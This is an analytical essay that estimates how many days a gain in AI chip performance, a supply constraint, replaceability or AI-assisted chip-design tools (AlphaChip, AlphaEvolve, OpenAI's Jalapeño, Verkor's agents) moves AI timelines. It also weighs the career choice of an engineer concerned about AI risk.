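A given gain in compute saves less time when compute is growing faster, because the industry would have reached the same level sooner anyway. If compute is growing fivefold a year, for example, a 10% gain saves about three weeks. For small gains, the time saved is nearly proportional to the gain, so each extra percent of total compute saves about 2.3 days at the faster rate and 4 days at the slower one.

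Choosing g is the hard part because it depends on what limits each buyer. If the engineer's chip only cuts electricity use by a third, buyers limited only by power can run 50% more chips on the same supply, so their g is 50%. If those buyers accounted for 5% of spending, the shift would be about 6 to 10 days, provided they also found the money for the extra chips. For buyers limited only by money, g would be close to zero, because they would gain only what they save on electricity.

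Where a chip's share of computing power is known, it is a better value for s than its share of spending. Using spending assumes that the improved chips have average price-performance, but a chip can supply much more of the world's computing power than its share of spending suggests. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e accounted for 2.7% of spending and 6.9% of the computing power sold. At the slower growth rate, a 10% improvement in its speed would be worth 2.7 days based on its share of computing power, but only 1.1 days based on its share of spending.

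The full shift takes years to arrive because new chips join a stock of older ones. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year and nobody scraps old chips, chips less than a year old make up 60% of the stock. If every new chip gets a 10% gain, then after one year total compute is 6% higher than it would have been without the gain, and the shift is 23 days. The shift grows to 32 days after two years and approaches 38 as the old chips become a negligible part of the total. A developer that trains only on its newest chips would benefit sooner.

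The gain also doesn't speed up milestones that AI reaches before the chip is in use. If the engineer's design reaches data centers in 2029, and AI can do month-long software tasks in 2028, her work has no effect on that date, however good the chip is.

These estimates are for a whole project. If 200 people produced a 10% gain on 5% of spending, dividing the credit equally would give each of them between 8 and 14 minutes. That figure is of limited use to the engineer, because her decision depends on how the project would have gone without her, which could be almost exactly the same or quite different.

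### From compute to capability

These shifts are in when the industry reaches a given level of compute, but the engineer cares about when AI reaches a given level of capability. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, which ties the time horizon to compute, both dates eventually move by the same amount. A 10% gain in all research compute brings a given time horizon forward by 22 or 38 days once the extra experiments have improved the algorithms.

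If algorithms improve regardless of how much compute there is, the estimate is smaller. With the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that Genewein and colleagues use, the yearly growth in the formula's denominator is 3 × G, and a 10% gain on every chip moves capability forward by 13 days at the faster compute trend or 17 at the slower one. So the dispute over whether research depends mainly on chips or on researchers changes the estimate by roughly a factor of two, about as much as the choice of G does.

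### What if chips stopped improving?

The same arithmetic gives a rough upper bound on what hardware progress contributes. If price-performance stopped improving tomorrow but all other trends continued, including spending growth, training compute would grow by 5/1.49, or about 3.36-fold, a year.

On the current trend, training compute grows 3,125-fold in five years. At the lower rate, the same growth takes 5 × ln(5)/ln(3.36), or about 6.6 years. Five years of work by every chip designer and chip factory in the world therefore saves about 20 months. Epoch AI's interval for price-performance gives a range of 6.2 to 7.3 years for the slower growth.

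One project would have to outdo the rest of the industry combined to have a larger effect than this. Still, 20 months is a lot of time to prepare for powerful AI, and much more than the day or two from a modest gain on a niche chip. A person could reasonably think that hardware progress as a whole matters a lot to AI timelines but that her own contribution is tiny.

The bound is looser for the compute in newly sold chips, where better hardware accounts for more of the growth. Five years of growth at 2.5-fold a year would take almost nine years without better price-performance.

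### Which growth rate to use

Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while. Part of the gap comes from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4-fold a year according to Epoch AI. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4 gives 3.5, which leaves a further factor of about 1.4 a year to explain. That must come from developers putting a larger share of the world's chips into the largest runs, or keeping those chips busier. Neither can go on indefinitely, and runs will soon be too long to be worth extending. For milestones several years away, a G nearer 2.5 seems safer, which makes hardware gains worth more days.

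There are reasonable values in between. Epoch AI has also estimated that the total computing capacity of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. At that rate, a 10% gain on every chip is worth 29 days. The leading developers' compute is growing faster than the industry's. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Price-performance has improved 1.45-fold a year in current dollars, so their compute would be growing roughly 5.8-fold and 4.4-fold a year. The same 10% gain would then be worth 20 days to Anthropic and 24 to OpenAI.

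The 2.5-fold rate isn't settled either, because growth appears to have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI notes that this slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

### Peak speed and actual speed

Epoch AI's price-performance figures use the peak speed on each chip's specification sheet, but chips run well below that speed in practice. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared a model of inference with 111 test runs on Nvidia chips. The model fit best when it assumed the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory bandwidth.

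A constant shortfall does no harm to the estimate. If every generation delivers 65% of its peak, growth rates and percentage gains stay the same. The trouble starts when a project improves a part of the chip that isn't holding it back. Epoch AI assumes that serving a batch of requests takes as long as the slower of two jobs, doing the arithmetic and moving the data. For one large open model running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, with B users at once and before any correction for inefficiency, the times in milliseconds are roughly

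arithmetic: 1.5 × B

data movement: 869 + 0.5 × B

With 400 users, the arithmetic takes 600 milliseconds and the data movement 1,069. Chips that did arithmetic 10% faster would finish no sooner, so g is zero. With 1,000 users, the arithmetic takes 1,500 milliseconds and the data movement 1,369. The same improvement then raises output by 9.6%, before data movement becomes the limit. A chip could therefore meet a "10% faster" specification without delivering that gain on most of its buyers' workloads.

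The sales figures also include chips that aren't running yet because they still need a building and electricity. The delay affects when a gain arrives more than how large it eventually is, unless the delay keeps getting longer.

### If spending responds to price

The formula holds spending fixed, but companies may buy more chips when chips become a better deal. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Here the relevant price is that of a unit of computing power. If the elasticity is 1, buyers spend the same total and the formula is right as it stands. For a gain that reaches every chip, any other elasticity simply multiplies the shift:

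T = elasticity × ln(1 + g) / ln(G)

With an elasticity of 2, a 10% gain on every chip is worth 43 to 76 days. With an elasticity of 0.5, it is worth 11 to 19 days, because buyers keep part of the saving. Elasticity also changes the upper bound, which assumes that price-performance stops improving. With an elasticity of 2, spending would then grow more slowly too, and five years of training-compute growth would take almost ten years instead of 6.6. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would take 5.7 years. Of the assumptions here, fixed spending could change the answer most.

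A faster chip can also save more time than a cheaper one, even if both improve performance per dollar equally. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* notes that chip purchases leave out other capital costs, such as networking and data center construction. A chip that is 10% faster at the same price gets 10% more out of the whole data center, if nothing else slows it down, while a lower chip price saves money only on the chips. If chips made up 60% of the total cost, a price cut that raised their performance per dollar by 10% would let a company with a fixed budget buy about 5.8% more compute. Applied to every chip, the price cut would be worth 13 to 22 days, compared with 22 to 38 days for the speed gain.

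Good evidence on the elasticity is hard to find. In its study of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce it grew 3.4-fold. This suggests that buyers would use additional computing power. But demand has grown because AI has become more useful as well as cheaper, so the figures don't measure how much more companies would buy if the price alone changed. And companies can buy more only if manufacturers can make the extra chips.

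## Supply limits, prices and replacement: how much of a gain is additional

At the end of 2026, manufacturers can't make all the AI chips that companies want to buy. Customers of SK hynix, a South Korean company that supplies Nvidia with high-bandwidth memory, are asking for more than twice as much as it can deliver. If the engineer's chip costs less to make but needs as much memory as its predecessor, her company may be unable to produce more chips, and the world's compute may hardly rise. Even if it rises, a rival might have delivered the same gain a few months later.

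### The input that runs out first

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output, so that easing any other input adds little. A working AI chip needs a logic die, memory, packaging and electricity. If every chip needs fixed amounts of each, then

working chips = min(logic supply / logic per chip, memory supply / memory per chip, packaging supply / packaging per chip, power supply / power per chip)

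where "min" means the smallest of the four. Enough logic for 12 million chips is of little use if there is only enough memory for 8 million.

In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other logic dies went into phones, computers and networking equipment. AI companies could therefore get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, but getting more memory required new production lines.

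Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory almost exclusively for AI, so AI chip designers would buy most of it even in a glut, and these shares alone don't prove a shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) offers stronger evidence: all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix. Packaging had been the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, until the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC expanded its capacity. Within about a year, memory had become the main limit instead.

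Memory is still scarce, and SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Supplies of packaging and logic have tightened too. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC was short of capacity for packaging and for its two most advanced manufacturing processes.

Some observers think electricity now matters more than chips, at least in the United States. *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (刘, 2026), a November report from China's state news agency, takes this view. It cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centers will need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and fall 70 gigawatts short, or 33 gigawatts short if they generate their own power on site. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, cites figures from the insurance broker Howden that data centers' power demand is growing 19% a year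 and the grid 2%. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the country has enough electricity but has trouble getting it to where companies want to build.

TSMC disputes that power is the tighter limit. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the company's October call with investors, reports that TSMC sent its own teams to the United States to check on power supplies and data center construction. The company concluded that demand still exceeded what it could make, and that supply would be tighter in 2027. TSMC gains from persuading investors of this, but its customers' behavior supports the claim. They have signed contracts with SK hynix, backed by deposits, for more than half of SK hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028, which would be strange if they expected to lack the power to run the chips. Memory and advanced manufacturing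 probably limit the world's total, while power limits particular sites and could become the main American constraint by 2028.

### What the same 10% is worth

Suppose three projects each cut a chip's need for one input by 10% without making the chip slower. The table shows how much total compute increases, depending on what is scarce. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that memory makes up 63% of component costs and logic 13%, and assumes that buyers pay only for components.

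| Project | Memory is scarce | Power is scarce | Only money is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less logic per chip | 0 | 0 | 1.3% |
| 10% less memory per chip | 11% | 0 | 6.7% |
| 10% less electricity per chip | 0 | 11% | Small saving on bills |

The zeros are too strict, because designers can partly trade one input for another. On its October call, SK hynix said some customers are switching from twelve-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Twenty-four layers make two twelve-layer stacks or three eight-layer ones, so the same memory output makes 50% more stacks, and the customers can build more AI chips. Each stack holds a third less data unless the layers improve, though SK hynix expects denser layers to make up for much of the loss. Under these conditions, a software or chip design project that helped models run well with less memory would be very valuable.

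The engineer's power-saving chip helps most where power is scarce, but it may not reach data centers until 2029. She would have to predict which constraint will be binding three years from now, even though the last constraint to ease did so within about a year.

A new chip can also displace another company's. If her company obtains memory and packaging that would otherwise have gone into Nvidia's chips, the world gains only the difference between the compute her chips provide and the compute Nvidia's would have provided with the same parts. If that difference is small, her company could sell a million chips and add very little compute.

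### Who keeps the gain

A faster chip doesn't necessarily give buyers more compute for their money. Suppose a seller makes a $40,000 chip 10% faster and raises its price to $44,000. A buyer with a fixed budget then gets the same total compute as before, from fewer chips. Sellers can raise prices this way if customers have no good alternative.

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so producing what it sold cost about a quarter of what customers paid. After research and other operating expenses, it kept 67% of its revenue as operating profit. SK hynix kept 80% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). The growth rates in that article imply that its operating margin was about 47% a year earlier. SK hynix's revenue more than quadrupled over that year, and most of the increase became profit, as one would expect for the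 owner of a scarce input.

Nvidia may be losing part of its share to suppliers. It expects a gross margin of 71–72% next quarter (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Rising costs have also led it to change its pricing strategy for next fiscal year (Shilov, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026).

By Epoch AI's figures, Google's in-house TPU v6e delivered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025, but this compares Google's procurement cost with Nvidia's selling price. Nvidia's gross margin in autumn 2025 was 73.4%, so its production cost was about 27 cents per dollar of sales. If the GB300 earned the company's average margin, its performance per dollar of production cost would be nearly four times the figure in Epoch AI's table and about 1.5 times the TPU's, so pricing would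 account for the entire gap.

The same improvement by the engineer could therefore have different effects at different companies. If she makes Google's chips cheaper to produce, Google can buy more of them with the same budget, whereas Nvidia can respond to a saving on its own chips by leaving prices unchanged and keeping the money. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October, about three times its operating expenses. Google has begun to sell TPUs to other companies, and that competition could force Nvidia to pass on more of its savings to customers.

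Prices matter less when a shortage fixes the number of chips. If there is only enough memory to make 8 million chips and customers want 16 million, making each chip 10% faster adds 10% to the compute sold, even if the price also rises by 10%, as long as customers can afford it. Making each chip cheaper to produce adds no compute, because the seller can already sell every chip at the old price, so the savings mostly become profit.

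### Does cheaper compute increase its use?

When a technology becomes more efficient, people often use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. This offsets some of the energy saved by better engines or light bulbs, but with AI chips it can increase the effect of a hardware gain.

Epoch AI's data imply that spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so companies were buying about 40 times as much computing power. If better performance per dollar were the only reason for this growth, the rebound would be very large. The price elasticity of demand would be about 4, and a hardware gain would shift AI timelines four times as far as it would with fixed spending.

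The timing is evidence against this. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, spending rose sevenfold while performance per dollar rose by only about 7%. Over the next year and a half, spending rose only 2.2-fold while performance per dollar rose 2.4-fold. Since spending grew fastest when performance per dollar hardly improved, most of the growth must have had another cause, such as the success of ChatGPT and investors' belief in larger models.

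The data also don't show that the rebound was small. Shortages of packaging and memory held back purchases in the later period, and nobody knows how much companies would have spent if Nvidia's Blackwell chips had been no better than the H100. An elasticity of 1, which corresponds to fixed spending, is a reasonable central guess to test alongside higher and lower values.

The switch to shorter memory stacks is more direct evidence, because customers who used less memory per stack did not cut their orders. SK hynix told investors that customers wanted to build more AI chips from a limited supply, and it expected little lasting loss of demand. Buyers of an input this scarce put nearly everything they save into more compute.

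A rebound can also happen through investment, though slowly. If a better design makes each memory stack more valuable, memory makers have more reason to build factories. SK hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion the year before. But an advanced-chip plant that TSMC announced in October 2026 will not begin volume production until the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*.

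### If a rival would have done it eight months later

Replaceability is how soon someone else would have produced the same result if the project had not. Suppose the engineer's company makes every new AI chip 10% faster, no supply shortage limits the gain, and a rival would have achieved the same thing eight months later. After those eight months, new chips are equally fast with or without her company's work, so the only remaining advantage is the extra speed of the chips that customers bought during that period.

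Those chips quickly become a small part of the total as the industry grows, assuming again that purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's rate, and that nobody scraps old chips.

1. Set the installed compute at launch to 1. Without the project, it grows to 2.5^t after t years.
2. Purchases in the first D years, before the rival's version arrives, add up to 2.5^D − 1. With D equal to two-thirds of a year, this is 0.84.
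3. The share of the original gain that survives after t years, for any t beyond D, is

remaining share = (2.5^D − 1) / 2.5^t

After three years, installed compute has grown 15.6-fold. 0.84/15.6 is about 5%, so an advantage that began as 10% on each new chip is then about 0.5% of all installed compute. The next table converts this into days with the formula for a one-time gain.

| Time since launch | Extra compute, rival after 8 months | Shift | Extra compute, no rival | Shift |
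|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4.6% | 18 days | 4.6% | 18 days |
| 1 year | 3.4% | 13 days | 6.0% | 23 days |
| 2 years | 1.3% | 5 days | 8.4% | 32 days |
| 3 years | 0.5% | 2 days | 9.4% | 36 days |

If powerful AI arrives three years after the launch, the rival reduces the project's effect from about five weeks to two days. This result depends heavily on the rival's delay. After three years, only 1% of the gain remains if the delay is two months, compared with a third if it is two years. The result also depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrived eight months after the launch, the rival would have made no difference.

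The delay is hard to estimate because a better competing chip isn't necessarily a replacement for the idea behind an earlier one. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's GB300 appeared two quarters after the GB200 and offered about a third more performance per dollar. A chip that beat the GB200 by 10% on that measure would soon have looked obsolete. But if its designers had found an idea that Nvidia could also have used in the GB300, and that nobody else would have found for years, the idea could have kept adding 10% to every later generation. So the engineer needs to estimate when someone else would have had the same idea, not when someone will sell a faster chip.

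Some effects of those eight months can outlast the chips. Researchers with more compute may find a better algorithm sooner, and they keep it after the hardware advantage is gone. But they may not keep their whole lead, since others would probably have found the algorithm later. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, each improvement also makes the next one harder, so the effect of a temporary boost to experiments fades over time instead of growing.

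A change in an industry standard could last longer, and the formula does not account for it. If programmers wrote their software for the number format or chip-to-chip links of the first successful design, later designers might have to copy it, whether or not the rival's approach would have been better in the long run. The formula also leaves out the effect on investors. A chip's success might persuade them to fund similar companies, and the rival's version eight months later might not have done so.

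### Will someone else do the work anyway?

The engineer can make the same argument about her own job. If she turns it down, the company will hire the next candidate, and the chip will come out at about the same time. Some people conclude that she should take it, since it is better for the job to go to someone who worries about AI risk.

Around the time of GPT-4, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether those who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance AI capabilities. It published the 11 answers it received as *Anonymous advice*. One respondent noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, and argued that one more person would add a six-thousandth to a field where companies already had billions of dollars in incentives to do the work. Another agreed that speeding up capabilities is bad, other things being equal, but thought that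 an engineer's effect is usually small and could easily be outweighed by influence over an employer, better safety research and useful experience.

The six-thousandth is an average, and a third respondent argued that averages are misleading in a field with "an extreme concentration of talent." In the earlier example, a team of 200 brought AI forward by one to two days, or 8 to 14 minutes per person. If one designer was responsible for half the gain and the company could not have replaced her, her share would be 13 to 24 hours.

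Whether a company can replace someone depends on the labor market. When one qualified person stays out of a field, pay rises slightly, which attracts some other people and leads employers to hire a little less. In the standard model of supply and demand, the number of jobs filled falls by

demand elasticity / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

The elasticities measure how strongly employers and workers respond to pay. If supply were three times as responsive as demand, for example, the field would lose a quarter of a worker for each person who refuses. If training a specialist takes ten years, supply can hardly respond in the short run, and the field loses almost a whole worker. The replacement also leaves a job somewhere else. If that job was at another chip company, the industry may be no better staffed than if nobody had replaced the engineer who refused.

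This reasoning also causes a problem when everyone follows it. If each of 10,000 chip designers decides that refusing is pointless because the other 9,999 would carry on, all of them carry on. If a thousand refused together, employers would run short of good candidates, and the calculation for a single replaceable worker would no longer apply. One of the most pessimistic respondents to 80,000 Hours objected that taking such jobs undermines the cultural effect of conscientious people refusing to do the work. Engineers could make refusal more effective by publicly pledging to work only for companies that meet certain safety standards, which would show employers how many candidates they were losing.

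But collective refusal works only if there is a collective. An engineer who quietly turns down a job, and whose choice influences nobody, still has only her own small effect. She also bears the full cost, which might be a career she has trained for since university. The argument is stronger for someone well known in the field, or for someone who can act together with colleagues. (Some people reject the whole calculation. They think it is wrong to contribute to a serious harm even if someone else would do it anyway, and for them an estimate of replaceability doesn't settle the matter.)

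The respondent who gave the figure of a six-thousandth made an exception for major labs and funders. That exception also matters for founders, who may bring in investors, attract people from other fields and provoke competitors, whereas an engineer who joins an established company adds to work already under way. Critics of OpenAI, for example, have argued that its founding in 2015 made it much harder for AI developers to coordinate. Someone who joined in 2022 could influence its later projects but had no part in the decision to found it.

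This difference affects D in the replaceability formula. A new employee at a company in a crowded market might speed up a gain by weeks. If a founder pursues an approach that nobody else would have tried for five years, no rival erodes the advantage in the first three years, and 94% of the gain is present in the installed compute. One respondent, who thought that working on capabilities at a large lab was probably good on balance, made an exception for results of that size, writing that an employee whose insight would bring AGI forward by six months should probably not tell their employer.

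## Tools and AI systems that speed up chip design

Suppose the engineer also has an offer from a company that writes chip-design software. Its product would help every team that uses it find improvements sooner, year after year. Her power-saving chip would have only a level effect, but a design tool can have a growth-rate effect, which means that hardware improves faster each year and the total time saved keeps growing.

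### A lead that keeps growing

Suppose a tool that every chip designer uses raises the yearly improvement in price-performance from 49% to 55%, and spending on training grows as before.

1. Of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, spending supplies a factor of about 3.36.
2. With the tool, training compute grows by 3.36 × 1.55, or about 5.20-fold a year.
3. The 3,125-fold growth that now takes five years then takes ln(3,125)/ln(5.20), or 4.88 years.
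4. The industry gets there 0.12 years early, which is about 44 days.

After the first year, the lead is 9 days, less than half of what a one-time 10% improvement to every chip would save. In the third year, the lead grows larger than the time saved by that improvement.

But this assumes the growth rate stays at 55%, and a single tool probably can't keep it there. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that most new technologies are at best a one-off multiplier on researchers' productivity. Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first, so a team with a better tool reaches the hard ones sooner. Growth then drifts back toward its old rate, but the extra progress already made remains (a level effect).

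The last column of the table shows this for one set of assumptions. The tool starts with the same effect, but each doubling of price-performance cuts the growth from a given research effort by 29%.

| Years of growth on the old trend | Every chip 10% better, once | 55% a year, permanently | 55% a year at first, then fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 days | 9 days | 8 days |
| 5 | 22 days | 44 days | 27 days |
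| 10 | 22 days | 87 days | 37 days |

In the fading case, the lead never exceeds 43 days. The tool would have to keep improving to hold growth at 55%. AI models improve much faster than ordinary design software, so AI design tools are more likely to raise the growth rate for good.

### Where the time goes

Chip design starts with the architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units the chip has, how much memory sits near them and how data moves around. Engineers then describe the logic in a language such as Verilog. During verification, they check that this description does what the architects intended. In physical design, they use software to convert the description into logic gates and to place and wire those gates on the die. The team then sends the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

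The whole process costs more than $400 million and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months, according to Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) in *Design Conductor 2.0*. They work at Verkor, a startup that builds AI agents for chip design, so they have some interest in making the old way look slow. But HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives a similar timeline for leading chips, two to three years from concept to tape-out.

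Verification takes much of that effort because mistakes are expensive. A company can fix a software bug with an update, but fixing a chip may require a new set of masks, the stencils a factory uses to print the chip's layers. A set for TSMC's newest process costs over $30 million.

Software can shorten every stage before tape-out, though not equally. Writing Verilog resembles programming, which AI agents already do well. Layout is a search through a huge number of arrangements, so better search helps directly. Verification is harder to shorten because the tests have to run on simulators that are far slower than the chip itself. Architects can test ideas faster with AI, but they still have to guess which models their customers will run in three years. After tape-out, the pace depends mainly on factories.

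### AlphaChip and its baseline

Google's AlphaChip, introduced in 2020, works on one part of physical design: where to put a chip's large blocks. It treats placement as a game in which a neural network, starting with an empty grid, places one component at a time and receives a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. The network learns to place components better over many attempts. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip produces layouts in hours instead of weeks or months, and that Google used these layouts in three generations of its TPU. The Taiwanese chip company MediaTek also adapted AlphaChip for its own chips.

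Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested the public version of Google's method against other placement methods, including a stronger form of simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps those that help. They released their own test chips and used a commercial tool to measure power, speed and area after wiring. They argue that nobody outside Google has confirmed the important claims that the method scales to large designs and that practice on earlier chips improves it.

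The effect of practice on AlphaChip is hard for outsiders to test, because Google trains it on blocks from earlier TPUs, which other researchers don't have. The method also needs many attempts to learn, because it gets no reward until it has placed everything. In Google's published comparison, AlphaChip's placements have shorter wires than those of Google's human engineers, but *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists several other things that matter to a placement, including power delivery and whether the wires can be routed.

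Google used the layouts in chips it manufactured, which is good evidence that they work. It isn't evidence of how much AlphaChip sped up chip design, because that depends on how it compares with the best other tool Google could have used, not with a person working for weeks. The possible time saving is also modest. If AlphaChip took two months off a two-year design, and the chip needed another year to reach customers, the total time would fall by about 6%.

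### AI inside a conventional design team

AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, uses language models to propose changes to code, scores each proposal automatically and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimized heavily, and that the change passed verification for an upcoming TPU. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company now uses the system regularly in TPU design.

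AlphaEvolve's best-measured results are in software. It sped up a kernel, a small program that does one heavy calculation on the chip, by 23%. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. By the formula for a one-time gain, at the fivefold growth rate, the first result equals a little over two days of growth in Google's training compute, and the second about a day and a half. The faster engineering may matter more, since AlphaEvolve optimizes a kernel in days and experts used to take weeks.

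OpenAI's Jalapeño is the most important case from 2026 because it is a full-size AI chip that has been manufactured. OpenAI designed it with the chip company Broadcom to run trained models. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI helped the team go from initial design to tape-out in nine months.

The nine months are not quite comparable with the usual two to three years, which are counted from the concept. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of OpenAI's conference talk, dates the architecture concept to late 2024 and tape-out to late 2025. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring. Either timeline is still very fast for a company's first chip.

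It is unclear how much of the speed came from AI, since nobody built the same chip without it. When OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño in June, it also credited Broadcom's expertise and said its models had accelerated only parts of the design process. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI spent a lot of money and had an excellent team.

OpenAI compared individual circuits with human-designed versions. AI improved one kind of multiplier by 56%, but it shrank the matrix engine, which does most of a chip's arithmetic, by 10% and the vector units by 8%. If these blocks fill half the die, the chip needs about 5% less logic. Logic makes up 13% of component costs, so this would save well under 1% of the total, but OpenAI used the space for more computing power instead.

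By OpenAI's measurements, the finished Jalapeño chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell chips on three public models. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of the tests, think Nvidia's newer Rubin is a fairer comparison. Jalapeño still performs better than Rubin per megawatt, but about the same per dollar. This advantage comes from the whole design, including many decisions made by people, so not all of it is due to AI.

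### Chips that AI designs almost alone

Smaller companies have handed nearly the whole design process to AI agents. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that Verkor's agent turned a 219-word specification into the layout of a working processor in 12 hours. The processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz in the design tools and performed about as well as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011.

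The second version, two months later, could handle tasks 80 times as large. In 80 hours it designed an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the memory a language model uses to keep track of a conversation. The method shrinks that memory by a factor of 4.3, so an accelerator for it is useful while high-bandwidth memory is scarce. The agent worked from a research paper, an existing software version and about a page of instructions, then fitted the design onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

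Verification was the weak point. The agent found and fixed a bug in its own circuit for calculating exponentials, but Verkor had too few simulation servers to test a complete model on more than 64 tokens (word fragments) of text, while real conversations run to many thousands. On the much smaller task of designing a circuit that adds two numbers, the agent spent most of its effort on testing and generated 918,000 tests. More capable agents may write better tests, but the computers that run them will still cost money.

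Architect Labs, another startup, announced in August 2026 that its AI had designed and verified an accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification that two people wrote. Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* reports that Redwood has 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, but this figure is a projection from an FPGA to a Samsung manufacturing process. The company can regenerate and recheck the design within 48 hours of a change, except for whole-chip tests, which have to wait for conventional design software to finish.

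In November, a startup's agents went further and invented a new processor architecture, Frostbite. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that Frostbite achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core, or 3.83 times on programs that AI had not tuned for Frostbite. These results also predate manufacture, and Frostbite is a general-purpose processor, not an AI chip.

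None of these designs is close to a leading data-center chip in size. According to an investment newsletter republished in Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), the main barrier is data, because chip companies keep their real designs and engineering experience to themselves. That favors companies like Google and Nvidia over newcomers. Investors have valued Ricursive Intelligence, which the AlphaChip team founded, at $4 billion. The company has trained its own language model for chip design, and its *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a general-purpose version.

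Cheap design could matter even if AI never beats the best human teams, because more companies could afford custom chips. Suppose each custom chip saves its owner $4,000 compared with buying one from Nvidia. At a design cost of $400 million, the project breaks even at 100,000 chips. If design were free but the masks cost $30 million, it would break even at 7,500. Many more companies could then avoid paying Nvidia's margins, provided they could get memory and factory time.

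### How fast can the feedback loop turn?

Better AI could design better chips, which would run better AI. Forethought distinguishes three such feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and programs for existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, it improves the chips themselves. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and chips.

A cycle of software improvement can take days or weeks. OpenAI's engineers used AI to write kernels for Jalapeño, and for some parts of one model the kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in under two weeks. The company could use each improvement immediately, without manufacturing new chips. How long such gains can continue on a fixed stock of chips depends on whether research labor can replace compute.

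Jalapeño shows how much slower the chip-technology loop is. Hiring began in mid-2024, tape-out followed in November 2025, and by August 2026 the team had been testing real chips for about three months. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026. Shan and colleagues expect most of the currently scheduled chips to arrive at the end of 2027, nearly three and a half years after hiring began. About two of those years come after tape-out, and they would remain even if AI had done all the design work in two weeks.

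An experienced company can move faster. Nvidia completed the tape-out of Rubin in October 2025 and sold about $20 billion of Rubin systems in the quarter ending October 2026. So even if design were instant, one turn of this loop would take at least roughly a year for Nvidia and two for a newcomer with today's factories.

Shortening the design stage, even by a lot, gives hardware a one-time improvement. Hardware keeps improving faster only if designers also find more improvements each year than they did before. Suppose AI takes a year off the design of every chip. The chips on sale at any moment then contain ideas that would otherwise have arrived a year later. If all gains in price-performance came from design, this would be a one-time gain of 49%, which would bring training compute forward by about 90 days. The true figure would be smaller, because part of the progress comes from new manufacturing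 processes, which arrive on the factories' schedule.

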